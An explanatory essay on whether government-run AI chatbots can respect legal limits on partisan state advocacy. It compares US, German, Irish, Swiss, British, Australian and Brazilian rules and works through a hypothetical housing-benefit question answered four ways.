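# Can state-deployed persuasive AI respect rules against partisan government advocacy?

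## Government information, policy advocacy and campaigning

Government communication is whatever public bodies tell the people they serve, such as how to renew a passport, when a tax falls due, or why parliament raised the pension age. In many democracies, a government may use public money to inform citizens and explain its policies, but not to campaign for its own re-election or, in some countries, for one side of a referendum. The court cases behind this rule concerned leaflets, newsletters, press releases and advertisements. Public bodies now also answer citizens through state assistants, which are chatbots or agents that answer in the state's name. Unlike a leaflet, a state assistant writes a new text for every person who asks.

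### Why governments speak

Under the Australian Department of Finance's *Australian Government Guidelines on Advertising and Information Campaigns by non-corporate Commonwealth entities* (2025), citizens have equal rights to information about policies that affect their entitlements, rights and obligations, and governments may spend public money on providing it. The guidelines also let departments try to change what people think and do, and give immunisation rates and attitudes to domestic violence as examples. The norm against campaigning is therefore much narrower than a ban on state persuasion.

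Emergencies show clearly why governments need to inform and persuade the public. According to the OECD's *Redefining the role of public communication in an evolving information ecosystem*, governments needed official notices to put lockdowns into effect early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and later needed campaigns to build confidence in vaccines. Even courts that restrain government speech allow this kind of communication.

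Citizens also need to know the government's reasons to judge what it does. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 27 February 2018*, treated the power to inform as part of the task of governing, so this power needs no separate statute. It covers measures already taken, future projects, and warnings and recommendations to the public.

### Why they may not campaign

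One reason for restricting government campaigning is that public money belongs to voters on both sides. In 1927 the Supreme Court of California considered a city utility's spending of $12,000 on banners, windshield stickers, circulars and newspaper advertisements in support of a bond measure. It held that voters who opposed the bonds had the same right to those funds as voters who favoured them. The court still relied on that reasoning in *Vargas v. City of Salinas* (2009).

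The Irish Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Patricia McKenna v. An Taoiseach and Others (No. 2)* (1995). The government had £500,000 for publicity in favour of removing the constitutional ban on divorce, and four of the five judges held that it could not spend public money to promote a Yes vote. Justice O'Flaherty thought that neither mild wording nor a small sum was a defence. Justice Egan dissented, reasoning that parliament had voted the money for the referendum, that no text forbade this use of it, and that the choice belonged to the executive.

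The fact that public money belongs to everyone does not by itself justify the rule against partisan government advocacy. Pacifists pay for armies, and opponents of a housing policy pay for the housing. O'Flaherty's judgment contains a better argument, which is that one-sided spending places the voting rights of one group of citizens above those of another. Voters authorise a government to spend everyone's money on its programme. That authority does not extend to campaigning in an election, where voters decide whether the government keeps it, or in a referendum, where citizens have kept the decision for themselves.

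Holding office already gives incumbents an advantage. In their *Joint Guidelines for Preventing and Responding to the Misuse of Administrative Resources* (2016), the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional matters, and OSCE/ODIHR, which observes elections, list staff, money, buildings, prestige and public presence among an incumbent's resources. No rule can remove all of this advantage, but rules can stop an incumbent from adding a publicly funded campaign to it. The guidelines accept that the ordinary work of government must go on during an election, and the German court accepts that how well a government performs will affect votes.

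Some evidence suggests that such additions matter. Hoepers (2020), in *Government Advertising, Political Behavior, and Electoral Effects in Brazil*, combined spending records from Brazilian municipalities with a survey experiment on 1,800 people and found that government advertising affected incumbents' vote share and turnout. Brazilian mayoral races are very different from a chatbot in a country such as Denmark, so the finding supports the concern but doesn't show how large the chatbot's effect would be.

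The German judges also argued that in a democracy political will should form among the people and pass from them to the state, and that a government can reverse this process by using its authority and resources to support a party. The case concerned a press release on a ministry's website, in which the education minister wrote that the "red card" should go to the opposition party AfD rather than to the chancellor. Publishing a press release costs almost nothing, as does generating one more chatbot sentence, so a rule based only on the misuse of money would do little to restrain either. The court also held that the state must remain neutral between parties outside election campaigns, since people form political opinions all the time.

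Ministers may still argue for a proposal in interviews and speeches, and O'Flaherty called it unrealistic to expect a government to be neutral on a proposal it had itself put to the people. *Government in disregard of McKenna principles*, in The Irish Times, reports that a later Irish chief justice restated the position that the government may campaign by any method except with public funds, and that information it hands out must be "equal, fair, impartial and neutral". A minister can also speak as a party politician, but a state assistant has no such second capacity because public money pays for every answer it gives.

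### Four kinds of speech

The OECD distinguishes public communication, which serves the common good, from political communication, which relates to parties and elections, but acknowledges that the distinction is "often not clear-cut in practice". A four-step scale describes the practice better than these two categories do.

Service information tells people what they can claim, what they must do and how. Explanation of a policy sets out what the policy does and why the government adopted it, attributing those reasons to the government. Defence of a policy, or policy advocacy, argues that the policy is right and answers its critics. Electoral advocacy, or partisan advocacy, promotes or attacks a party, a candidate or a side in a popular vote.

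Lawyers rarely disagree about service information or electoral advocacy. The Australian Department of Finance does not count a routine mailing to benefit recipients as a campaign, and it bars campaigns from naming the governing party or attacking the opposition's policies. The Supreme Court of California considers publicly funded bumper stickers and television spots for a ballot measure clearly improper.

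Most of the dispute is about explaining and defending policy. A research note by the Bundestag, the German parliament, lists what a 1977 constitutional judgment allows: setting out present and future policy, explaining unpopular measures, and telling people in plain language what laws contain. Explaining an unpopular measure tends to make it somewhat less unpopular. The Federal Constitutional Court also expressly permits the government to defend its policy, even against criticism from a political party, provided that it stays objective and does not answer abuse with abuse. Australian government campaigns, by contrast, must be free of political argument, though they may encourage "informed consideration of issues". In a referendum, the two upper steps of the scale merge, because defending the proposal means taking a side in the vote. For hard cases, courts have developed tests that cover much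 more than the wording.

A message's accuracy does not determine whether it is government information, policy advocacy or campaigning. During the United States government shutdown of 2025, the Department of Education gave employees a sample out-of-office message saying that the department could not reply because its funding had lapsed. It then overrode the employees' own messages with one that blamed Democratic senators for blocking the funding bill. Both the sample and the replacement explained why someone who had emailed about a student loan would get no reply, but the replacement also told them whom to blame. *Judge says Education Dept. partisan out-of-office emails violated First Amendment* (Turner, 2025) quotes the department's spokeswoman on the replacement: "Where's the lie?" A federal judge ruled that the department had violated its employees' right to free speech, a ground that does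 not depend on whether the message was false.

### What a state assistant is made of

Most recent chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that has learned from a large body of text and generates answers to written requests. A public body does not have to train its own. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes a Swiss tool for officials that runs on a model from Meta, and a British one, since wound down, that was a "wrapper" around models from outside companies. The operator gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see, such as "answer briefly and do not discuss parties". In retrieval, the system looks up documents, such as the ministry's own web pages, and passes them to the model to use in its answer. Personalization means changing a message according to what the system knows or infers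 about its recipient, such as their age, income, the wording of their question and possibly their political leanings.

Personalization can change the substance of an answer as well as its tone. AlgorithmWatch asked LLMs for the kind of briefing an official might want, and varied the politician who would receive it. In one example, replacing a centre-left politician with a centre-right one, or the reverse, flipped the answer about which policy position the evidence "most strongly supports", even though the request had repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. The tests show that a single name in the input can be enough to change the conclusion, but they were small, many similar changes had no such effect, and the requests imitated officials rather than citizens.

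### One question, four true answers

Suppose a country introduced a housing benefit last autumn that pays half of any rent above 35 per cent of household income. Over the previous three years, rents had risen by 19 per cent and wages by 8 per cent. The benefit costs €600 million a year. Critics expected landlords to raise rents to capture the benefit. An official review after six months found no such increase, but warned that it was too early to be sure. The main opposition party, the Civic Party, voted against the benefit and promises to replace it with a tax credit.

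Five weeks before a general election, a tenant asks the state assistant what the new benefit is and whether it would help. The tenant gives a monthly income of €2,400 and a rent of €1,120. The rent is €280 more than 35 per cent of the income (€840), and the benefit would be €140 a month. The Civic Party's tax credit would be worth €110 a month to the same household. Here are four answers the assistant might write.

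| Kind of speech | Answer |
|---|---|
| Service information | The benefit pays half of any rent above 35 per cent of your household income. On your figures that is €140 a month. You can apply online with your tenancy agreement and three recent payslips. |
| Explanation of the policy | Parliament created the benefit last autumn. The government's stated reason was that rents had risen by 19 per cent in three years and wages by 8 per cent. It costs €600 million a year. You would receive €140 a month. |
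| Defence of the policy | Rents have risen more than twice as fast as wages, and tenants should not have to wait years for new homes. The benefit would give you €140 a month now. Critics predicted that landlords would raise rents to absorb it. The official review found no such increase. |
| Electoral advocacy | You would receive €140 a month. The Civic Party voted against this benefit and has promised to abolish it. Polling day is in five weeks, and you can check online that you are registered to vote. |

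Every factual statement in the table is true, so a line-by-line fact-check of the electoral answer would find nothing to correct. The answer does not ask for a vote, and each of its sentences could appear in a neutral voter guide. It persuades by mentioning the tenant's money, the party that threatens it and the election date together, and by leaving out the tax credit. With the credit included, the tenant would lose €30 a month under the Civic Party's plan, not €140.

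The line between explanation and defence is less clear. The defence omits the review's warning about its short time span. If the assistant restored that warning and cut the sentence about what tenants should have to endure, the answer would be close to an explanation. The explanation also somewhat favours the government, because it gives the government's reason for the benefit but none of the opposition's reasons for voting against it. An opposition politician reading it five weeks before polling day might well call it a defence.

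A ban on naming parties would not solve the problem either. A tenant about to sign a two-year lease may sensibly ask whether the benefit will survive the election, and an honest reply has to mention the Civic Party's promise to replace it with a credit.

### The question for an outsider

In the older disputes, the contested material was public. The German press release was on a public website until the court ordered the ministry to take it down. In the Salinas case, where residents accused their city of using public money to fight a tax repeal, the Supreme Court of California printed the disputed flyer and newsletter as appendices to its judgment. By contrast, when an AI system answers a tenant's question about the housing benefit, only the tenant and the system's operator may ever see the answer, and the tenant cannot know what the neighbours received.

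The Californian judges also say that an agency is properly informing the public when it gives a fair presentation of the facts in reply to a citizen's request. Nearly everything a state assistant writes is a reply to a request, but someone who cannot see the replies cannot check whether they present the facts fairly.

Volume makes this harder. If the assistant holds five million conversations in those five weeks and one in a hundred contains electoral advocacy, it will send 50,000 partisan messages at public expense. An inspector who read 100 conversations at random would have a 37 per cent chance of finding none of these messages. Finding one would not show whether it was a stray error or part of a pattern that reached some kinds of voters more than others.

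So the question is whether an opposition party, a court, an auditor or an outside researcher can tell which of the four kinds of speech the system produces, how often and for whom, across millions of private conversations.

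## How the law tells information from advocacy

Governments rarely admit that they are campaigning, so a court or regulator has to infer it from evidence such as a message's wording, its author's purpose, who paid for it, when it went out and who received it. Legal systems differ on which evidence should be decisive, so they also differ on the housing-benefit answers, most of all on the one that defends the policy without mentioning a party.

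### The author's purpose

The Hatch Act, the main United States law on the political conduct of federal employees, restricts activity based on its purpose. Its regulations, collected in eCFR's *Political Activities of Federal Employees*, define political activity as "an activity directed toward the success or failure of a political party", a candidate for partisan office or a partisan group. Federal employees may do much of this off duty, including managing a campaign, but not on duty. The Act also bars them from using their official authority to affect the result of an election. An investigator must therefore identify a person who acted and show a partisan aim, and treats the text of a message mainly as evidence of that aim.

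A message can be quite hostile to a party and still pass. In July 2024 Education Secretary Miguel Cardona emailed student-loan borrowers after federal judges had temporarily blocked the Biden administration's debt plan. Cardona wrote that "Republican elected officials" were "siding with special interests". DFI (2024), a conservative policy group, complained to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), the agency that enforces the Hatch Act. It pointed out that the email went to several hundred thousand people on the eve of the Republican National Convention, from an official account and under the department's seal.

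The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) found no violation. Its announcement, *OSC Announces Hatch Act Enforcement Decisions* (2024), notes that Cardona did not refer to candidates, elections or voting. According to Government Executive's *Does agency messaging blaming Democrats for government shutdown violate the Hatch Act?*, OSC's lawyers saw no sign that Cardona meant to influence the election. They added that the office had not historically treated a reference to a party in a discussion of pending legislation or government policy as political activity.

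Government Executive asked lawyers about the 2025 shutdown messages, and they disagreed about how far that reasoning goes. Kevin Owen, who represents government workers, thought the loan email was a weak precedent because it went to borrowers and explained why their debt relief had stalled, whereas the shutdown banners addressed anyone who visited a government website. Donald Sherman of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington expected OSC to clear the banners too, given its past decisions. If Owen is right, a message looks less like campaigning when it reaches the people a policy affects and explains their own situation. Nearly every answer from a state assistant, even a partisan one, fits that description.

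The Hatch Act also has a gap for AI. The regulations define an employee as an individual and do not cover the president, the vice president, or independent contractors. If a language model produces electoral advocacy that no official asked for, no employee has broken the rule. If an outside company wrote the system prompt, the Act may not apply to the company's staff either.

The Hatch Act applies to a civil servant who campaigns with an AI tool. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Files Disciplinary Action Complaints Against Two Federal Employees* (2026) describes an employee who used an official Veterans Affairs email account and a government-licensed copy of Microsoft Copilot to make campaign flyers and help several partisan campaigns. There is little doubt about the purpose of a campaign flyer, but a line in a system prompt such as "mention the other parties' plans when users ask about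 the benefit" could be meant to serve voters or the government. An investigator would have to look for the purpose in the correspondence of the officials who approved the line.

### The money and the hidden source

Congress also bars agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised. For fiscal 2026, the ban is in section 718 of the main financial services appropriations act, quoted in Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda*. The ban dates from 1951 and, unlike the Hatch Act, expressly covers work by private contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, has developed three categories of forbidden communication.

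Purely partisan material either has no connection to an agency's duties and is completely political, or aims to help a party or candidate. Protect Democracy gives the example of a 2005 GAO decision about an Education Department contractor that analysed, among other things, whether media coverage showed the Bush administration and the Republican Party as committed to education. Self-aggrandizing material glorifies an agency or an official. An example is a presidential advisory committee that hired a publicity expert although its only legal function was to advise the president.

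Covert material hides the government's role from its audience. The leading social media case is GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a rule on which waters federal law protects, and it promoted the rule through Thunderclap, a service that posted one message from many people's accounts at once. The EPA wrote the message, which included the words "I support EPA's efforts". On 29 September 2014 it appeared on 980 accounts, with a potential audience of 1.8 million.

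The 980 supporters knew who had written the message, but their 1.8 million friends and followers did not. GAO treated the supporters as a channel and their friends and followers as the real audience, so it found that the message was covert propaganda. The EPA objected that the message mentioned the agency and linked to its website, but GAO answered that neither detail identified the EPA as the author. The EPA (2016) still referred to "alleged violations" in its formal reply the following September.

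GAO cleared two other parts of the same publicity campaign. In #DitchtheMyth, the EPA again gave people ready-made posts in favour of its rule, but each post ended with the agency's Twitter handle, which GAO considered sufficient disclosure. In #CleanWaterRules, the EPA credited its rule with benefits for health and the economy. GAO did not consider this self-aggrandizing because the goal was not to win praise for the agency. Neither decision depended on whether the posts gave the case against the rule.

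A state assistant that carries a ministry's name would therefore satisfy the rule against covert propaganda, however one-sided its answers were. The risk arises when users publish its text under their own names. If a tenant asks for help with a letter to the local newspaper and the assistant drafts one praising the housing benefit, readers would take it for a neighbour's opinion. In 1986 GAO objected to editorials that the Small Business Administration had written for newspapers to print, because readers could not tell where they came from. The tenant's letter is a weaker case because the tenant asked for it, whereas the EPA chose its message and then recruited people to spread it.

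The EPA also broke a separate ban on urging the public to lobby Congress about pending bills. One of its blog posts linked to two environmental groups' pages, which had buttons for writing to representatives. GAO held that the agency had associated itself with those appeals by linking to them. The text behind one of the buttons changed between GAO's visits in June and September 2015. An assistant that links to outside pages in its answers creates the same risk, and its operator may not know what a page contained on the day a citizen opened it.

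The low cost of a chatbot answer is no defence under section 718. Protect Democracy, citing a 2017 GAO decision, says there is no minimum sum, so even a single retweet counts. The amount spent can be hard to calculate. The EPA, for example, paid staff to write its posts but did not record their time by platform or project.

### Style, tenor and timing

California's courts look at the communication as a whole. In 1974 the state's parks department allegedly spent more than $5,000 promoting a $250 million park bond on the ballot. In *Stanson v. Mott*, Justice Tobriner (1976) held for a unanimous court that an agency may not campaign with public money unless the legislature has clearly authorised it. An agency may inform voters if it presents the relevant facts fairly. Tobriner took his definition of fairness from a New Jersey case about a school building programme. Under that definition, voters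 must be told all the consequences, good and bad, including the higher tax rate.

When a publication is neither clear advocacy, like a bumper sticker, nor clear information, like a fair answer to a citizen's question, Tobriner told courts to consider its "style, tenor and timing." The opinion gives the example of a school district that ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day before a bond election. The advertisement announced a classroom emergency in capital letters and listed reasons the school needed money. It never asked for a Yes vote, but California's attorney general considered it an improper use of public funds.

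Sam Stanson alleged that he asked the parks department for information about the bond and that it sent him promotional material in return. A reply to a request is therefore not automatically information, which matters for chatbots because they also answer requests.

In *Vargas v. City of Salinas*, the city argued for a simpler test, under which only an express call to vote one way would count as campaigning. The Supreme Court of California rejected this test. It imagined billboards across Salinas warning that six recreation centres, the municipal pool and two libraries would close if voters repealed the utility tax. The billboards would include no express call to vote one way, but the judges thought it would "defy common sense" to deny that they were campaigning.

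The city had in fact published a list of threatened services, and the court allowed it. The list appeared on a one-page flyer that residents could pick up at city hall and in libraries, and in a regular issue of the quarterly newsletter. The judges gave three reasons:

- The information mostly concerned past and present facts, including cuts that the council had already voted to make if the tax went.
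- The tone was moderate, and nothing urged residents to vote a particular way.
- The city had used its ordinary channels in the ordinary way.

Much the same facts would therefore count as campaigning on a billboard and as information on a library counter. Justice Moreno, in a concurring opinion, separated limits on what an agency communicates from limits on how it spreads the message. A state assistant does well on limits on how a message is spread, because citizens come to it with their own questions. But its answers are harder to check against ordinary practice. The court could see that the disputed newsletter was a regular issue in a familiar style. A chatbot has no regular issues, so a comparison would require records of how it answered similar questions before the campaign.

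The court also held that the city did not have to print its opponents' arguments, and that a public body may express an opinion on a ballot measure as long as it does not pay for a campaign. It rejected the objection that the test was too vague. But Orrick's *FPPC Puts Focus on Public Agency Bond Issue Mailers* (2024), a law firm's note on a school district's mailings, complains that agencies have had to draw the line "without clear guidance from the courts".

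### The likely effect on voters

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set its test on 2 March 1977, in a case about government publicity before an election. According to a summary by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Zulässigkeit der Öffentlichkeitsarbeit von Regierungen in zeitlicher Nähe zu Wahlterminen* (2007), the government must avoid both open and hidden advertising for a party. It must also take special care with any measure that could influence the campaign, "gewollt oder ungewollt" (intentionally or not). A German court therefore does not need the proof of purpose that OSC looks for.

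Signs of a violation can appear in the content, presentation, quantity and timing of government publications. A brochure's promotional presentation may outweigh its information, or the government may publish more before an election even though citizens don't need more information. Close to polling day, even a factual, soberly presented report on the government's achievements can be unlawful if the government spends heavily on it and distributes it widely. A court then considers whether the measure could have swayed voters towards the government and whether an effect on the result can be ruled out.

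Quantity matters more for a state assistant than for a brochure. Suppose the system adds one accurate sentence about the government's record to each of five million answers. Together, those sentences might look like advertising, even though no single answer would. The operator could reply that every answer met a real need for information because someone had asked for it. Even in the strictest period, German law permits purely informative publications if a pressing occasion requires them and they do not affect party competition. A tenant's question is a good occasion to explain the amount and the application form, but a weaker one to mention how quickly the government acted.

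One German case involved something close to a personalized answer. The Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes, a state constitutional court, found that the state government had intervened in the campaign for the August 2009 Saarland election with a brochure, a series of advertisements called "The Premier informs", and a letter from the premier that came with state employees' payslips. Like the tenant's answer, the letter combined political publicity with news about the recipient's own money.

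The Federal Constitutional Court's *Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 27. Februar 2018* (2018), its judgment in the "red card" case, also relies on likely effect. An official's negative assessment of a party's event interferes with the party's rights if it could deter people from attending, and the party need not show that anyone stayed away. But the government cannot simply stay silent, because the 1977 ruling, as the Bundesregierung's *Right to information* summarises it, obliges it to inform people comprehensively on key issues.

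Similar evidence matters under Britain's Local Government Act 1986, which binds local councils but not ministries. Under section 2, a council may not publish material that "appears to be designed to affect public support for a political party". Because the test is how the material appears, a court does not have to establish what officials privately wanted. It must consider the material's content, style, timing and likely effect on the people addressed. It must also consider whether the material names a party or promotes a view on a controversial question that is recognisably one party's and not another's. A council can therefore breach the section by defending a policy, even if it names no one.

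The Act defines publication as communication addressed to the public or a section of it. This definition clearly covers a leaflet, but a council could argue that it doesn't cover the assistant's private answer to one tenant. The better reading is probably that the council addresses the public by offering the assistant to everyone, but Parliament chose the wording decades before a public body could write a separate text for each resident.

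### When the policy is on the ballot

Ireland's *McKenna* judgment requires less evidence than any other test here. A court only has to find that public money paid for material favouring one side. The rule covers only referendums, so it does not apply to a defence of the housing benefit before a general election.

Switzerland, which holds national votes several times a year, lets the government take a side. In June 2008 voters rejected, by about three to one, an initiative that would have largely silenced the government before popular votes. A milder rule then became article 10a of the Federal Act on Political Rights. It requires the government to inform voters completely, objectively, transparently and proportionately, and to set out the main positions taken in parliament. The government may recommend how to vote but may not contradict parliament's position.

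The Irish government may not pay for a leaflet recommending a Yes vote, while every Swiss voter receives an official booklet that includes a recommendation. When official information in Switzerland is unlawful, it is usually because it omits a fact or an argument, or because the effort behind it is out of proportion to the need. To find an omission, a court has to know what the author left out, so in a case about housing policy it needs to know more about the subject than an Irish judge would.

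### The tests applied to the tenant's answers

In the table, the tenant asks about the housing benefit five weeks before a general election. For *McKenna* and the Swiss rule, the vote is instead a referendum on the benefit itself. For the 1986 Act, the assistant belongs to a local council. The entries are predictions, because the courts and regulators dealt mainly with printed matter, broadcasts and mass emails.

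| Test | What decides | Service information | Explanation | Defence | Electoral advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatch Act | An employee's partisan aim | Passes | Passes | Passes | Probably fails if an official ordered it |
| Section 718 | Partisan content, self-praise or a hidden source | Passes | Passes | Passes | Unclear |
| *Stanson* and *Vargas* | Style, tenor and timing | Passes | Passes | Unclear | Probably fails |
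| German judgment of 1977 | Capacity to influence the vote | Passes | Unclear | Probably fails | Fails |
| Local Government Act 1986 | Apparent design to affect party support | Passes | Passes | Unclear | Fails if a private answer is a publication |
| *McKenna* | Public money for one side | Passes | Unclear | Fails | Fails |
| Swiss article 10a | Completeness, objectivity and proportion | Passes | Passes if it adds the opponents' reasons | Passes if it adds the opponents' case and the review's warning | Fails |

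The tests differ most over the defence. Its plea that tenants should not have to wait and its omission of the review's warning matter little under the federal American rules. Both count against it in California, though a court there would also have to decide whether defending a policy can amount to campaigning when the policy is not on the ballot. A North Carolina court thought it could, in a case that the California Supreme Court describes with approval. The town council in that case planned to spend $200,000 promoting "managed growth" during council elections in which growth was a main issue. No incumbent was standing, but the court stopped the spending because the advertisements favoured the candidates who agreed with the council.

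The electoral answer is harder to defend under the Hatch Act than Cardona's email was, because it mentions polling day and voter registration. Without that last sentence, the answer would still criticize a named party in a message about a policy, which OSC accepted in 2024. The tenant would hardly notice the difference, since everyone knows there is an election in five weeks. The result is less certain under Section 718 because the answer also tells the tenant about the €140, which is clearly the agency's business. To find a violation, GAO would have to conclude that the answer was designed to help a party.

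A New York case shows how much the choice of test matters. Before the 1992 presidential election, a state agency published a newsletter on welfare reform which claimed that Republicans, led by the Bush administration, wanted to "slash assistance to the needy". The state's highest court held that this was improper, according to *Vargas*. The newsletter and Cardona's email both used an official channel in an election year to accuse Republicans of harming the people a programme served. The New York court considered what the newsletter conveyed to voters, while OSC looked for an intention to affect the election.

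### Why policy advocacy passes in the United States

U.S. federal law mostly restricts partisanship, and the Hatch Act regulations define "partisan" as related to a political party. Defending a policy doesn't meet that definition, even if only one party supports it. The regulations also treat most referendums as nonpartisan, so the Hatch Act would not stop a federal employee from arguing for one side of a ballot question that isn't identified with a political party.

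GAO likewise gives agencies wide discretion to explain and promote their views. In 2010 it reviewed a government website promoting President Obama's health reform while the bill was before Congress. Visitors could sign a form letter to the president supporting the administration's position. GAO found no self-aggrandizement, because the site was not designed to persuade people of the health department's importance. It also found no unlawful lobbying, because the letter went to the president and contained no direct appeal to contact Congress.

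There is a reasonable argument for letting agencies defend contested policies. If doing so counted as campaigning, an opposition party could silence an agency simply by opposing its work. The agency would also find it harder to correct false claims, which was the EPA's stated aim with #DitchtheMyth. Tobriner, distinguishing lobbying from election campaigning, adds that voters elect officials partly to propose laws, and that when an agency argues for a bill before the legislature, other interested parties can attend the hearing and object.

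That last argument is weaker for publicity aimed at citizens, and weaker still for a private conversation. Opponents of the EPA's water rule could at least read the agency's public posts and answer them, but the Civic Party cannot answer a defence of the housing benefit that only one tenant has seen.

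## Limits on government communication before elections and referendums

Judging a message's purpose, tone or likely effect takes time, and a court may not rule before the vote. Many countries therefore add a simpler rule that bans certain kinds of government communication in the weeks before polling day, whether or not anyone could prove that the communication was partisan.

### How a date-based rule works

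Brazil's limit on institutional advertising, meaning publicity for the programmes, works and services of public bodies, is fairly typical. Article 73 of the Elections Act of 1997 bars officials from authorising such advertising starting three months before polling day, which in 2026 meant 4 July. The rule applies only to the levels of government whose offices are up for election, so in 2026 it covered the federal and state governments but not city halls. State companies may still advertise products that compete in the market, and a government facing a grave and urgent public need, such as an epidemic, can ask the electoral courts for an exception.

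Other countries fill in the same details differently.

| Rule | What starts it | Example | Who settles exceptions and doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, general elections (convention) | A date the government announces, close to the dissolution of Parliament | 25 May to 4 July 2024 | Senior officials and the Cabinet Office |
| Britain, referendums (section 125) | 28 days, counting polling day as the last | 27 May to 23 June 2016 | The Act lists the exceptions |
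| Australia (caretaker conventions) | Dissolution of the House of Representatives | From 28 March 2025 until the result of the 3 May election was clear | Agency heads, with advice from the prime minister's department |
| India (Model Code of Conduct) | The Election Commission's announcement of the timetable | 16 March to 6 June 2024 | The Election Commission |
| Mexico (article 41 of the constitution) | The start of the campaign | 1 March to 2 June 2024 | The constitution lists the exceptions; electoral authorities interpret them |
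| Brazil (Elections Act, article 73) | Three months before polling day | From 4 July 2026 for the vote on 4 October | The electoral courts |
| Spain (electoral law, article 50) | The decree calling the election | 30 May to 23 July 2023 | Electoral boards |

Mexico's rule is the broadest, suspending all government propaganda in the mass media at every level of government. The only exceptions are information from the electoral authorities, information on education and health services, and information on civil protection in an emergency. A television spot about a housing benefit would fall outside these exceptions, however neutral its wording.

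Spain's rules restrict content as well as timing. Public authorities may not organise or pay for any act that refers to their achievements, or that uses images or phrases similar to those in the campaign of a party contesting the election. Authorities may still tell people when and how to vote. India's code similarly bars advertisements at public expense and the use of official media to publicise achievements for the governing party's benefit. It also bars ministers from announcing grants or laying foundation stones.

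The British and Australian conventions rely more on officials' judgement. British ministers remain in charge of their departments, and essential business continues. Departments generally pause paid campaigns but still answer routine factual enquiries. Australian departments review their current campaigns and normally stop those that feature ministers or deal with issues the parties dispute, though a campaign can continue if the opposition agrees.

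Neither convention is a statute, nor is India's code, which grew out of an agreement among political parties. India's Election Commission still enforces the code under its constitutional power over elections, and in March 2024 it told the government to stop a WhatsApp mailing.

According to the dates in the table, a question from a tenant about the housing benefit five weeks before a general election would fall within the pre-election period in Britain, Australia, Mexico, Brazil and Spain. The service answer should be safe in all five. The defence of the policy is riskier, especially in Spain, because its statement that the official review found no rent increase comes close to claiming an achievement. But these rules were written with advertisements, ceremonies and broadcasts in mind, so a ministry could argue that a private reply is not "propaganda in the mass media" in Mexico or "institutional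 advertising" in Brazil.

### What the United States has instead

The United States has no general pre-election blackout on executive branch communication. The Hatch Act and the ban on unauthorised publicity apply all year, so a department may defend a policy on the eve of an election if it could lawfully do so months earlier.

Members of Congress may send official mail to constituents without paying postage, but they may not send mass mailings in the 60 days before an election in which they are candidates. The postal statute defines a mass mailing as more than 500 pieces with "substantially identical content", and excludes direct replies to people who have written in. This definition made sense for newsletters, but a state assistant would fall outside it on both counts, since it writes a different text for each person and writes only when someone asks. The provision does not bind departments,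 but if a government copied its wording to regulate a state assistant, the rule would almost never apply.

### The leaflet that came before the date

Britain's statutory limit for referendums is section 125 of the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000*. For the 28 days ending on polling day, it restricts what ministers, departments, local authorities and other bodies funded mainly by public money may publish. Its heading is *Restriction on publication etc. of promotional material by central and local government*, but the text covers any material that gives general information about the referendum, deals with the issues it raises, argues for an answer or encourages people to vote. A department therefore may not publish even a balanced factsheet on the question during that period, although section 125 allows it to publish an argument for one side beforehand.

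This happened in 2016, when the UK government sent a leaflet to about 27 million households explaining why it believed that a vote to remain in the European Union was "the best decision for the UK". The leaflet cost about £9.3 million, including some £2.9 million for a website and online promotion. Homes in England received it from 11 April, and those in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland received it in May, after elections there. The 28-day period began on 27 May, and the referendum took place on 23 June.

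For comparison, the law let each of the two official lead campaigns spend up to £7 million in the ten weeks from 15 April. The government spent more than either campaign was allowed, and much of its mailing arrived before the spending limits took effect.

Ministers replied that the public wanted information and that the government was entitled to explain its position. The Swiss government regularly recommends how to vote, so taking a position was not outrageous in itself, but a Swiss booklet must also set out the main opposing positions. The British leaflet's title alone would have put it in breach of the Irish *McKenna* judgment.

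A longer period would have covered this leaflet, but a later government could get around any fixed date by posting its own leaflet a few weeks earlier. A fixed date also rests on the assumption that a message has most of its effect around the time it goes out. That is roughly true of a television advertisement, less true of a leaflet that people keep at home, and not true of a chatbot that a ministry sets up in January and voters consult in June.

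Section 125 has a second gap, which is wider for a state assistant. According to the official explanatory notes to the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000*, the ban covers what a public body offers to everyone, but exempts material "specifically requested by a member of the public". In 2000 this sensibly allowed a department to send a document to a citizen who wrote in and asked for it. But a chatbot writes in response to users' requests, so the exemption could cover everything it writes throughout the 28-day period.

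A court could read the exemption more narrowly, so that it protects only the part of an answer that responds to the question. If a tenant asks how much the benefit pays, the exemption would cover the amount but not a paragraph on why the other side is wrong. This seems the better reading, but it requires judging content, which a date-based rule was supposed to avoid.

### Brazil's rule on chatbot voting advice

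Brazil took the opposite view of requests. On 2 March 2026 its Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which writes the detailed rules for elections as well as judging disputes, unanimously approved TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). It forbids internet providers that offer AI systems to do the following, "ainda que solicitado" (even if requested) by the user:

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties;
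- give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly, including through automated answers.

Other clauses cover sexual imagery of candidates and electoral advertising that amounts to political violence against women. Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted the resolution, said the ban on recommendations was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in voters' decisions.

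The ban on voting advice took effect on publication, seven months before the vote, and is not limited to a pre-election period. The same resolution also contains a conventional date-based rule. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, the rule bars new AI-generated content that uses the image, voice or statements of candidates or public figures, even if it is labelled. The court apparently set different periods because a fake video does most harm when nobody has time to rebut it, while voters may consult a chatbot at any point.

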